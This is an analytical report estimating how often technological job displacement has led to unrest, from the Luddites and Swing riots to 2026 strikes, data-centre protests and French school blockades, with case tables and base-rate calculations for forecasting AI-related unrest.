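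The Swing riots reached 45 counties, which was most of the counties in England and Wales. Counted by decade, the rate of unrest in England is 100%, because workers attacked machines in all eight decades from the 1760s to the 1830s. The rate is also 100% if we count the threshing machine as a single technology, but that is only one case. These rates cover many of the same events as the parish figures.

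An occupation is probably the most useful unit for measuring displacement, because it shows whether people who lost the same work found other work. A parish is too small to show that, and a decade mixes dozens of trades together.

### Counting by general-purpose technology

AI is often compared with electricity or the steam engine, so another approach is to count by major technology. Economists call these general-purpose technologies. They spread across most of the economy, keep improving and make many other inventions possible. In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of them, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology.

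The more recent entries are easy to connect to unrest. German rebels printed their demands in 1525, crowds wrecked early factories in Lancashire, and the women of Uşak attacked steam-powered mills. Electricity led to strikes in Sweden, and computers led to the Wapping dispute. Railway workers, car workers and airline pilots have also gone on strike, though seldom because they objected to the technology itself.

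However, each of these technologies was in use for decades or centuries, in many countries. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey's *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* acknowledges that such a technology rarely has a definite starting date, and that any dates researchers choose must be somewhat arbitrary. It cites a study that dated the electricity era from 1894 to 1930. The Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires all fell in those years, but no one attributes their collapse to electrification.

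Hardly any entry can be tied to unrest that brought down a state. Three-masted ships carried the Spaniards who destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires, but those empires fell to conquest rather than unrest. States rarely fall, and when they do, it is for many reasons at once. The states that survived were using the same technologies.

The list is also disputable. In *Economic Transformations*, a review of the book of the same name for the economic history site EH.NET, Mokyr (2006) asked why the list included ships and printing presses but not the screw, the pulley and the ball-bearing. Bekar and colleagues note that some scholars recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution. The denominator could therefore be three or well over 24.

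More seriously, the list may favour disruptive technologies. Lasers weren't among the 24, but Bekar and colleagues now count them as general-purpose and say they caused little disruption because they fitted easily into the existing economy. The list also has no entries for the spinning jenny, the shearing frame or the threshing machine, so it omits most of the machines that English workers broke.

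### Fourteen displacements

A count by occupation avoids some of these problems. The one below uses displacements described earlier, which makes it a convenience sample, meaning a set of cases chosen because they were easy to find. It follows these rules:

- Each case is one occupation in one country or region that lost work to one kind of technology after 1760.
- At least a few thousand workers were at risk, and there is some evidence of how they responded.
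- Unrest counts if the technology was at least a contributing condition. Disputed cases count, but votes do not.
- Each case gets the highest level of unrest that it reached anywhere, between the technology's arrival and the point when most of the work had gone.

The rules exclude Swedish electrification, which created jobs, and the Grand Canal, where the government was not adopting a new technology. They also exclude Swedish ironworkers, because the research on them doesn't cover protest, and some smaller trades such as the calico printers of Prague.

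The columns reflect conditions that economists think matter. In a 2026 newspaper interview quoted in *What history can teach us about AI backlash* (Wyler, 2026), Voth argued that unrest requires large job losses among people who share strong interests at the same time and in the same place. Many entries are rough judgements.

| Workers | Share of workforce | Pace | Other work | Organisation | Highest level of unrest |
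| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand spinners, England | 8% of the population | Decades | Little | None | Riot with troops |
| Hand spinners, Normandy | Unclear | Years | Little | None | Riot with troops |
| Cloth finishers, England | Under 1% | Years | Little | Strong | Riot with troops |
| Stocking knitters, English Midlands | Under 1% | Years | Little | Informal | Riot with troops |
| Handloom weavers, Lancashire | A few per cent | Decades | Little | Informal | Riot with troops |
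| Farm labourers, England | Very large in the countryside | Decades | Little, except near towns | None | Riot with troops |
| Handloom weavers, Silesia | Unclear | Decades | Little | None | Riot with troops |
| Bootmakers, England | About 2% | Decades | Good for young men | Union | Strike |
| Hand spinners, Uşak | Large locally | Unclear | Little | None | Riot |
| Rickshaw pullers, Beijing | Large locally | Five years | Little | New unions | Riot with troops |
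| Telephone operators, US | Under 1% | Decades | Good for newcomers | Union in some cities | None known |
| Farm workers, US | About 40% | Decades | Mostly good | Weak | Strike |
| Longshoremen, US Pacific coast | Under 1% | Decades | Guaranteed pay instead | Strong union | Strike |
| Printers, London | Under 1% | Days | Little | Strong unions | Riot |

Ten of the fourteen cases (71%) meet the low bar for unrest, which is any violent protest. Eight (57%) meet the high bar, which is a protest in which the authorities used soldiers or militia, or in which the government was in danger.

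Whether an episode meets the high bar depends partly on how the country kept order. London had no professional police force until 1829, and much of England had none for years afterwards, so magistrates who faced a large riot had to ask for soldiers. The police at Wapping dealt with 12,500 marchers without soldiers, but a crowd of that size in 1812 would almost certainly have met troops.

In these cases, the size of the loss does not predict violence. American farming lost most of its workers without a revolt, while the croppers, a tiny trade, fought hard. A lack of other work predicts violence in every case. All ten groups with little other work rioted at some point, and none of the four with better prospects or guaranteed pay did.

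That pattern is too neat to trust, because anyone who fills in such a table already knows who rioted and may well judge a rioting trade's prospects more harshly. The London printers, for instance, had skills that some of them could presumably have used elsewhere. A better test would have one person judge the workers' prospects without knowing how they responded, and another record the unrest.

### How easily the rates change

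Two of the cases are especially doubtful. The English hand spinners reach the top level because soldiers helped disperse the crowds in Lancashire in 1779, but most of the job losses came later and met little resistance. If the period began in the 1780s, they would count as quiet. In Normandy, machine-breaking was part of a much larger revolt. According to Saylor Academy's article, the Réveillon riot in Paris in April 1789, the rural panic known as the Great Fear and the municipal revolutions that summer all involved some machine-breaking. This could mean that machines were important to the French Revolution, or that crowds in 1789 were destroying many kinds of property.

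The Luddites also appear three times, as cloth finishers, stocking knitters and handloom weavers, but they could reasonably count as one case. Their protests overlapped in 1812, when food was expensive everywhere, and all three reach the top level because of the same deployment of about 12,000 soldiers.

The absence of displacements that caused no unrest matters more than any of this. According to the American Economic Association's article on the Swing riots, more than 90% of jobs have disappeared since the Industrial Revolution, mostly in losses that each affected a few per cent of the workforce. If a typical loss affected 3%, an industrial country would have had about 30 of them (90 ÷ 3), and three or four such countries would have had about a hundred. This estimate is very rough, since farming alone accounts for a large part of the 90%, but it suggests that a table of fourteen cases is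 missing most of the displacements.

| Change to the count | Any violent protest | Troops used or government in danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Luddites counted once | 8 of 12 (67%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Two doubtful cases recoded as quiet | 8 of 14 (57%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| 30 quiet cases added | 10 of 44 (23%) | 8 of 44 (18%) |
| Both recoded and 30 quiet cases added | 8 of 44 (18%) | 6 of 44 (14%) |
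| Both recoded and 100 quiet cases added | 8 of 114 (7%) | 6 of 114 (5%) |

Recoding the two doubtful cases lowers the rate of violent protest by 14 percentage points. Adding a hundred quiet cases as well lowers it by another 50 points. The final figure is probably too low, because some of those hundred trades must have rioted somewhere. Adding small trades known to have rioted, such as the Prague printers and the fork-makers of Saint-Étienne, would raise the rate slightly.

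### What no cases can prove

Unrest over a technology did not bring down a state in any of the fourteen cases, though this does not show that the risk is zero. The French monarchy fell three years after the Rouen riots, but spinning machines had very little to do with it.

Suppose each displacement has the same probability p of bringing down a state. The chance that n independent displacements all pass without a collapse is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention is to find the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, and to treat anything higher as implausible:

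(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of n cases ended in collapse, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, provided n is more than about 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With a hundred cases, the limit is about 3%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, a paper on small medical trials, recommends the exact formula for small samples. With fourteen cases, that formula gives a limit of 19%.

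In the table's four British and American cases since 1900, no government sent troops against protests over the technology. This is weak evidence that governments are unlikely to do so, because with only four cases, the true rate of sending troops could be as high as 53% by the same formula.

Doctors face this problem when a drug trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Historians would hardly have missed the collapse of a state, so the main weakness for that outcome is the number of cases. Seven of the fourteen are also from Britain, so the cases are not independent, and even 19% is a little too low as an upper limit.

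### Other attempts at a count

Nobody seems to have published a count of unrest across a defined set of cases in which technology displaced workers. François Jarrige's history of machine-breaking in the early industrial period, which Perez (2010) reviewed in *Les machines en procès*, is a study of riots. *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (Barnett, 1926) instead begins with skilled trades that machinery was displacing, which is a better starting point for a count.

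The online essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* comes closest to a tally. It takes its list of the five largest technological transformations in history from ChatGPT: agriculture, writing, metalworking, fossil-fuelled industry, and electricity together with computing and telecommunications. Asked whether there was a plausible case that each had harmed most of the people it affected in the near term, ChatGPT made a case for all five.

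The essay acknowledges that its question was leading, asked after a more neutral version had produced no mention of harm, and that five very different cases are a weak basis for a forecast. Even if the five cases were independent and correctly judged, inverting the formula above would allow a true rate of harm as low as 55%. The essay also gives counterexamples, such as vaccines and sanitation, which seem to have helped people from the start.

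More importantly, it counts harm rather than unrest, and a rate of harm near 100% is compatible with a much lower rate of unrest.

When Caprettini and Voth called such unrest rare, they may well have been thinking of all the losses of a few per cent that nobody has listed.

### The range that remains

The estimated share of displacements with violent protest ranges from 7% to 71%, and the share with protest that brought out troops or endangered a government ranges from 5% to 57%. The high estimates are correct only if the fourteen cases are typical, which is very unlikely because historians have written much more about riots than about quiet changes. The low estimates would require a hundred unexamined displacements to have all been peaceful, which is also unlikely.

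A reasonable range is perhaps 10% to 50% for violent protest and 5% to 40% for the more serious kind. These narrower ranges are judgements rather than calculated results. For the collapse of a state, the record supports only an upper limit, which is 19% based on the fourteen cases and about 3% if the hundred quiet cases are real.

Each of these chances covers one occupation over the whole time it took to lose its work, usually decades. If a displacement lasts 30 years and has a 30% chance of leading to violent protest, the chance in any one year averages about 1.2%.

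## How much unrest has AI caused so far?

AI has been spreading through workplaces since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. If a threatened occupation has an average 1.2% chance of violent protest each year, its chance over four years is only about 5%. For ten such occupations, the chance of violence in at least one would be 38%, assuming they are independent. Four years without violence would therefore prove little, especially if Hobsbawm was right that workers tend to attack machines in the first slump rather than when the machines arrive.

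In those four years, AI was an issue in several long strikes, and two attacks on people's homes made national news. Americans also held more than 200 demonstrations against data centres in 2026. But there seems to be no record of a riot by people who had lost their jobs to AI.

### Lawsuits and strikes

On 12 November 2026, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen, an American consumer organisation, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If it succeeded, it would do more to stop a technology than any crowd of machine-breakers did, although a lawsuit isn't itself unrest.

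Mass strikes count as unrest, and the best-known ones involving AI were in entertainment. American film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and actors for 118. Both groups wanted a larger share of streaming revenue and limits on AI. The writers' new contract barred studios from treating AI as an author or requiring writers to use it. The actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and be paid for them. Video-game performers struck for almost eleven months, from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI.

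The writers struck before the new technology had taken many of their jobs, as the Northampton bootmakers had in 1857. They were also still hard to replace, which probably helped them win concessions, as it had helped the Pacific longshoremen in 1960.

The number of strikes over AI depends on how one distinguishes AI from older automation. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed American ports from Maine to Texas for three days over pay and automation, but the automation they had in mind was mostly cranes and gates.

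### Data centres

Most of the protest has been about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. ACLED, an organisation that records protests and political violence around the world, counted close to 75 demonstrations against data centre construction in the United States between January and April 2026 (*United States and Canada Overview*, 2026). More than 40% of these took place in April.

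Data centre protests made up about 1% of American demonstrations over these months (75 of 7,526). ACLED counted 2,301 demonstrations of all kinds in its February overview, 1,269 in its March overview, 3,167 in April's and 789 in May's. In the last of those months the data centre share was about 4%, partly because other protests had fallen by three-quarters after the nationwide marches against President Trump in late March. These shares are rough, since ACLED's monthly periods may not line up exactly.

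The protests grew over the summer. On 18 July opponents held 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). This was nearly twice as many in one day as ACLED had counted in four months. A co-founder of HumansFirst, which coordinated the 18 July protests, used to lead part of the Tea Party, a right-wing movement against taxes and big government that began in 2009.

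Local campaigns blocked or stalled 48 data center projects worth $156 billion in 2025, Wooldridge reports. In the first three months of 2026, they blocked or delayed at least 75 worth about $130 billion, according to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes and considers the rise a lasting change. If the two counts used the same rules, the number of projects disrupted per month rose about sixfold, while their average value fell by roughly half.

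ACLED puts the number of American data centres planned or under construction at 3,000, so the 75 were about 2.5% of them. The Midlands Luddites destroyed about 4% of the region's stocking frames. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a delayed data centre may still open a year late or move to another county.

By the first quarter of 2026, campaigners had formed groups in 49 states, according to Gizmodo's *75 data center projects were disrupted in the first quarter of 2026*. State politicians responded quickly. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) reports an estimate of 300 state bills on data centres, AI or large power users in the first six weeks of the year. Maine's legislature passed a temporary statewide ban on new data centres in April. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it but said she would sign a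 shorter ban.

In Festus, Missouri, a town of 12,000, voters removed all four incumbent members of the city council after it approved a data centre. By August, Levy (2026) was reporting in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* that the issue had changed the national election campaign. This opposition works through elections and, in campaigns against individual projects, mostly through planning meetings and permits. Very little of it is unrest in the sense used here, though it has disrupted more investment than most riots.

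ACLED describes opposition to data centres as local and driven by worries about electricity, water and land, so these protests aren't mainly about jobs either. Someone whose electricity bill has gone up can oppose a data centre without caring what its computers do. AI is still an indirect cause of the protests, because demand for it is why companies are building so fast.

The hand spinners of Norfolk had no mill nearby to attack, but 42% of Americans live within five miles of a working or planned data centre, according to a Pew Research Center figure that ACLED cites. So a large share of people who lose work to AI will have an obvious place to protest. For now, most data centre protesters are people who live nearby rather than displaced workers.

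Other protests concern how people use AI and similar technology. ACLED's *United States and Canada* page notes that protests against Flock, a company whose cameras read car number plates automatically, surged in August 2026 to more than twice the number in any earlier month. These protesters object to surveillance, so no measure of job losses would predict their protests.

### Sabotage and violence

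Crowds have already destroyed machines that run on AI. In February 2024, people celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to a driverless Waymo taxi. In June 2025, people burned several more in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids.

A count of every crowd that broke a machine would include the crowds that attacked driverless taxis in Los Angeles and San Francisco. But the Los Angeles protest was about immigration, not the taxis, and the San Francisco crowd made no demands. The rickshaw pullers who wrecked Beijing's trams in 1929 had lost fares to the trams, whereas nobody has shown that either American crowd included many taxi drivers.

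By spring 2026, data centres themselves had apparently not been attacked in this way. ACLED's May overview described sabotage as a possibility.

Two attacks on people's homes took place in the same week of April 2026. On 6 April someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, and left a note opposing data centres. Gibson was at home but unhurt. According to Wooldridge, Gibson had supported building a data centre.

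On 10 April a man attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with an incendiary device that set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, police say, he threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that state prosecutors charged a 20-year-old from Texas with attempted murder. HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors brought explosives and firearms charges. The authorities allege that he meant to kill Altman and had written about the danger AI poses to humanity.

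Neither attack counts as social unrest here, because the accused in San Francisco seems to have acted alone and nobody has linked the Indianapolis shooting to a group. Neither was about lost work. They may matter as early signs of unrest, but the United States has had a lot of political violence by lone attackers recently. ACLED lists the murders of the activist Charlie Kirk and the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman in 2025, and an apparent attempt on President Trump's life in April 2026. Someone inclined to attack a public figure might have chosen a different target if AI had not been in the news, so two attacks don't establish that AI increased political violence.

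### Has AI taken many jobs?

If AI has displaced few people so far, the lack of riots is weak evidence of how displaced workers would react. The evidence on how many people it has displaced is mixed, and the job losses that researchers have found are mostly among the young.

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025). The paper uses monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, a large American payroll company. After late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, relative to less exposed occupations. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations.

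Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firms, so the result can't simply reflect bad years at firms that employ many programmers. It could still reflect something else that hurt junior staff. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in the year ChatGPT came out.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, 2025) studied about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. It identified firms adopting AI by looking for job advertisements for people to integrate it. These firms came to employ fewer junior staff than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissing more.

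In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, at 7,000 workplaces, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots, but they could rule out average effects of more than about 2% on either measure.

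The Danish and American findings conflict less than they seem to. An average over workers of all ages can hide a loss that falls mostly on beginners, and Danish employers may have reacted differently from American ones. The Danish study covers only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, and all three studies predate the much more capable systems of 2026, so they are weak evidence that the effects are still small.

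If employers are mainly cutting hiring, AI's effect so far resembles the later years of bootmaking, when young men stopped entering the trade. This kind of decline would cause little unrest at work even if the total job loss were large.

### Opinion and experiments

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. In a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Wooldridge cites another poll in which 40% feared losing their job to technology, up from 28% two years earlier.

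Few of these people protest. The 64% is roughly 170 million adults. Even if each protest on 18 July had drawn 1,000 people, the total would have been less than 0.1% of that number.

Experiments suggest that warnings about job losses don't easily change people's politics. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang (2025) gave about 2,400 American adults different forecasts of when AI would transform the economy, from 2026 to 2060. Reading a forecast made people expect automation somewhat sooner but barely changed their support for policies such as retraining or a basic income. Zhang's earlier experiments on automation had similar results. Both studied reactions to warnings, so they are weaker evidence about people who actually lose a job.

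Jacobs's survey covers opinions that are closer to unrest, although it isn't an experiment. The 26% of respondents who worked mainly for the pay had the most negative view of AI's effect on politics and were the most eager to dismantle existing political institutions. However, fear for their industry affected them less than it did other workers.

Jacobs also asked people how much guaranteed income they would need to leave their job. Those who thought AI was more likely to automate their work asked for less, by two to four percentage points of their salary for a typical difference in expectations. Perhaps they were already resigned to losing the job. If so, fear of AI may make some workers more willing to accept compensation than to fight for their jobs, but Jacobs can't tell whether the fear came before the willingness to leave.

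### The French school protests

The largest unrest that anyone has tied to AI took place in French schools. The first blockades were on 17 September 2026 in Créteil, a suburb of Paris, according to *France's students in revolt* (Bouchardon, 2026). *France's Student Revolt Exposes a State That Cannot Provide but Can Police* (Cayli Messina, 2026) reports that the protests affected 356 high schools by 30 September and that police had made more than 5,000 arrests by 5 October. That number of arrests is more than twice the number made in the months after the Swing riots began.

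Tens of thousands of people marched in student protests in France on 13 October, and there was violence in Paris, according to Euronews' *Violence in Paris as tens of thousands attend France student protests* (2026). After student representatives met the prime minister on 26 October, the government offered more money and university places. The Irish Times' *What do French student protesters want?* (2026) reported that the students would keep protesting anyway.

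On 3 November officials said pupils were blockading 48 of France's 3,700 high schools, while a student union said 500. Hürriyet Daily News' *Dozens of high schools in France blockaded* gives both figures, which differ by a factor of about ten even though the blockades were in public view. A week later unions walked out of talks over the presence of the far right, according to Euronews' *French pupils step up protests as government concessions fall flat* (2026).

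The students demanded repairs to their schools, smaller classes and more university places. The 2026 budget had removed 3,256 teaching posts, and public secondary schools had about 250,000 more pupils than in 2008. Bouchardon describes collapsing ceilings, rats and a shortage of chairs.

Some commentators attributed this to AI. Markovic (2026), in *Rebellion of French Students and a Futureless School System*, wrote that adults were building "armies and intelligent machines" and offering the young a future that looked threatening. McRedmond (2026), in *University education has become meaningless*, a column that The Irish Times filed under artificial intelligence, linked the riots to degrees that no longer guarantee a job. Reporters closer to the protests gave other reasons for the same anxiety. Richardson (2026), in *French Students Proclaim “the End of the Contemporary Era”*, found students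 who feared insecure, menial work, but attributed this to decades of lost industry. Bouchardon blamed austerity, rising unemployment and fuel prices.

The table applies the four meanings of "caused" to these protests and to two of the American disputes.

| Role of AI | Hollywood strikes, 2023 | US data-centre protests, 2026 | French school protests, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grievance | Yes, alongside pay | Sometimes, but more often power, water and land | No, the demands were about education |
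| Trigger | No, the contracts had run out | Often, when a company proposes a data centre | No, vacant teaching posts |
| Contributing condition | Yes | Yes, because it drives construction | Possible but unproven |
| Target | No | Yes | No |

It is hard to tell whether AI contributed to the French protests. Worry about future jobs, possibly due in part to AI, could have made students angrier about leaking roofs. The government's concessions didn't end the protests, which may mean the students had deeper complaints than the ones they listed. But the offer may also have been too small, since Bouchardon reports an estimate that renovating the schools would cost €40 to €50 billion.

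Comparing schools would help show whether fear of AI contributed to the protests. They began in poor suburbs where schools were short of teachers, which fits the students' own explanation. If fear of AI mattered a lot, the blockades would probably have been most common where pupils were heading for office work that AI can do, even in well-staffed schools. Researchers could also compare blockades at vocational schools, which a third of French high school students attend, with those at general schools in the same town. Nobody seems to have made these comparisons yet.

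AI may also have made disorder at the protests harder to control. *« Classes » dangereuses* (Berkovich, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine Causeur, reported that the government blamed AI for this, along with Snapchat and TikTok. That claim is not about jobs, and would make AI a tool for people who were already angry, as mobile phones were in Africa.

On present evidence, the French protests don't belong in a count of unrest caused by AI. Including them would add one of the largest youth revolts in recent French history to a record that otherwise consists of a few strikes and a few burned taxis. The protests do show that young people without a workplace to strike in can still act together by blockading their schools.

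### Isolated attacks or a united revolt?

Researchers disagree about what the first incidents mean. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada, whom Wooldridge quotes, warns that opponents of AI could adopt the violent tactics of groups such as the Earth Liberation Front, which attacked property in the name of the environment. He worries that extremists will target less protected people and institutions now that technology executives have bodyguards. The Indianapolis shooting fits that worry. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) also reports concern that people may become desperate when they keep hearing that AI is disruptive and inevitable.

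So far, the evidence for this warning is mostly two attacks and comparisons with older movements. But a violent movement of this kind needs only a few dozen committed people, so opinion polls and job losses would be poor predictors of one.

Carlos Felipe Balcazar, a fellow of the Institute for the Future of Work, explains in *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too* why he expects no mass revolt. He argues that AI divides workers by replacing some and making others more productive. His example is a factory where an assembler earns about 70% as much as a specialist who runs the machines. Automation threatens the assembler, who might strike, but the specialist gains more by working than by joining the strike. He thinks the Luddites were able to unite because machines deskilled a great many workers at once and left them no way to retrain. Even without a revolt, he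 expects divided workers to lose income and political power to the very rich.

The employment studies give the argument some support, since young workers' job prospects worsened while those of their older colleagues did not. But the argument exaggerates how united the Luddites were. They came from several trades with different complaints, and the croppers showed that a small trade can riot on its own.

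Workers who gain from a technology sometimes strike too, as they did in newly electrified Swedish parishes. Balcazar's specialist might likewise strike for a share of the profits.

His argument also depends on AI continuing to help skilled workers more than it replaces them. He doubts that AI will ever replace most labour, partly because of the halting problem, a proof that no program can tell in every case whether another program will eventually stop running. But very few jobs require this, and people can't do it in every case either. If AI learned to do the specialist's work too, the specialist would have the same reason to protest as the assembler.

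Balcazar may be right that AI divides people as workers, but some neighbours who disagree about almost everything else have already joined forces against local data centres. Wooldridge observes that Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Josh Hawley, on the right, can sound interchangeable on AI.

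## How should one forecast unrest during rapid AI deployment?

Most unrest in any country has nothing to do with new technology. A forecaster should therefore start with how often a country has serious unrest for any reason, and then estimate how much AI adds.

### How often unrest happens anyway

The International Monetary Fund's Reported Social Unrest Index (RSUI) measures the share of each country's news articles that are about unrest. A companion series counts major events, defined as sharp spikes in coverage. Barrett's update, *Reported Social Unrest Index* (2024), reviewed 13 months of events across about 130 countries. They included riots after a police shooting in France, protests over tax changes in Kenya, and a police strike over pay in Papua New Guinea. Many of the others concerned elections. Barrett linked none of the events to labour-saving technology.

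Counting a country's past events gives a yearly starting rate. Comparing the index between countries doesn't work, because newspapers cover some places much more closely than others. The threshold for an event is high. Dutch farmers' protests in July 2023 fell just short of it, and Barrett doesn't mention the Hollywood strikes under way at the time.

Redl and Hlatshwayo (2021), in *Forecasting Social Unrest*, trained a machine-learning model on more than 340 economic, social and political indicators to predict which countries would have unrest. It correctly forecast unrest in the following year about two-thirds of the time. The most useful predictors included existing unrest, rising food prices and the spread of mobile phones.

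A model that is right about two-thirds of the time can still give mostly false warnings if unrest is rare. Suppose 30 of 300 country-years (one country in one year) have unrest, and the model correctly classifies about two-thirds of the troubled years and two-thirds of the quiet ones. It would warn of unrest in 20 of the 30 troubled years and 90 of the 270 quiet ones, so only 18% of its warnings (20 of 110) would be correct. A warning would still be useful, because the chance of unrest without one would be about 5% (10 of 190).

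Such models work best on frequent events. PreventionWeb's *AI for social risk forecasting and explanation* reports accuracy of up to 76% for violence in eastern Congo, where frequent violence provides plenty of training data. No country has yet lost a large share of its office jobs within a few years, so there is no data on how people respond when that happens. To estimate AI's contribution to unrest, a forecaster has to rely on comparisons with earlier technologies.

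### Conditions that made unrest more or less likely

| Condition | Effect of AI on the risk of unrest | How sure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of job losses | Higher if the losses take years rather than decades | Fairly sure of the direction, very unsure of the speed |
| Share of workers affected at once | Higher | Moderately sure |
| Exit to other work | Higher where AI can also do the other work | Moderately sure |
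| Organisation and political weight | More lobbying and lawsuits, perhaps fewer riots | Unsure |
| Income support | Lower, as long as governments keep paying | Fairly sure |
| State power to repress or compensate | Could go either way | Very unsure |

AI could threaten many more people's jobs at once than the shearing frame did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, estimates that people can do about 34% of current job tasks remotely. Most earlier displacements affected a few per cent of the workforce, though the share of workers affected did not by itself predict violence in the historical cases.

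Whether displaced workers can find other work probably deserves the most weight. Among the fourteen historical displacements, a lack of other work matched violence better than any other factor, although hindsight may have made the match look closer than it was. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that AI could displace workers faster than new industries that need humans can appear. On the same figures, about two-thirds of job tasks can't be done remotely, so an accountant might still retrain as an electrician. That would take years, and if half the accountants in the country did it, electricians' pay would fall.

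Lawyers and accountants have more political influence than farm labourers had in 1830, when almost no labourers could vote. These professionals may get what they want from a legislature or a court without rioting. They can also strike, but AI that does their work makes them easier to replace, just as computers made the London printers easier to replace. Professionals who see this coming have a reason to strike early, as Hollywood's writers did, while they can still stop production.

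Governments may become better at suppressing protest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime impossible to remove. Democracies have also started to watch for violence. The OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) collects reports from May 2026 that American officials are treating anti-technology extremism as a new category of threat, along with complaints that this could mean spying on ordinary critics of AI. Repression could keep a country calm while its displaced workers are destitute, though it creates a new grievance if it goes wrong.

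AI may also give governments more money for compensation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests that automating even part of remote work could double the economy or multiply it by ten, while leaving most people economically marginal. A government that taxed a small part of that growth could afford generous support. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments counter the disruptive effects of rapid automation to keep politics stable, so concern about unrest could lead to compensation.

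### Budget cuts

The best statistical evidence on income support is indirect and comes from data on government spending. *Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) covers 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. For each country and year, it adds up the riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted coups reported in the New York Times. Every incident counts equally, so a peaceful demonstration by a hundred people adds as much to the total as an attempted coup.

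In years when government spending rose, countries averaged just under 1.4 incidents of unrest. The average was 2.7 in years with cuts of more than 3% of GDP and about 4 in years with cuts of 5% or more.

Those averages exaggerate the effect, because governments often cut spending in years that are troubled for other reasons. Ponticelli and Voth also ran a regression that adjusted for economic growth, population, type of government, the previous year's unrest, and lasting differences between countries. In that regression, an extra cut of 2.5% of GDP went with 0.16 more incidents per 10 million people, compared with an average of 0.72. At that rate, a cut of 5% would add about 0.32, or 44% of the average, whereas incidents nearly triple in the raw figures. The comparison is rough because the raw figures count incidents per country rather than per 10 million people, but the adjusted effect looks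 much smaller.

To test whether the cuts caused the unrest, Ponticelli and Voth used neighbouring countries' past budget decisions as an instrumental variable, on the theory that governments copy their neighbours. The results agreed with those of their simpler analyses. The method could mislead if unrest spreads across borders, as it did when news of the French revolution of 1830 reached other countries.

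Tax rises had little or no effect on unrest. If automation shrinks the revenue from taxing wages, which many governments rely on heavily, they can cut spending or tax something else, and this evidence suggests that cutting spending is more likely to cause unrest. Ponticelli and Voth's model predicts more unrest after larger cuts at every rate of growth, so there could be riots over reduced benefits even in a country whose economy was booming because of AI.

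The link appeared only in democracies. People in autocracies may have been too frightened to protest, or foreign newspapers may have reported a smaller share of their protests.

### The dispute over speed

Two groups published very different views of the pace of change on 10 November 2026. One was the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI good enough to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

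Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. They projected this forward in several ways and got dates for the AI researcher from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. A forecast of unrest based on their dates will probably need frequent revision.

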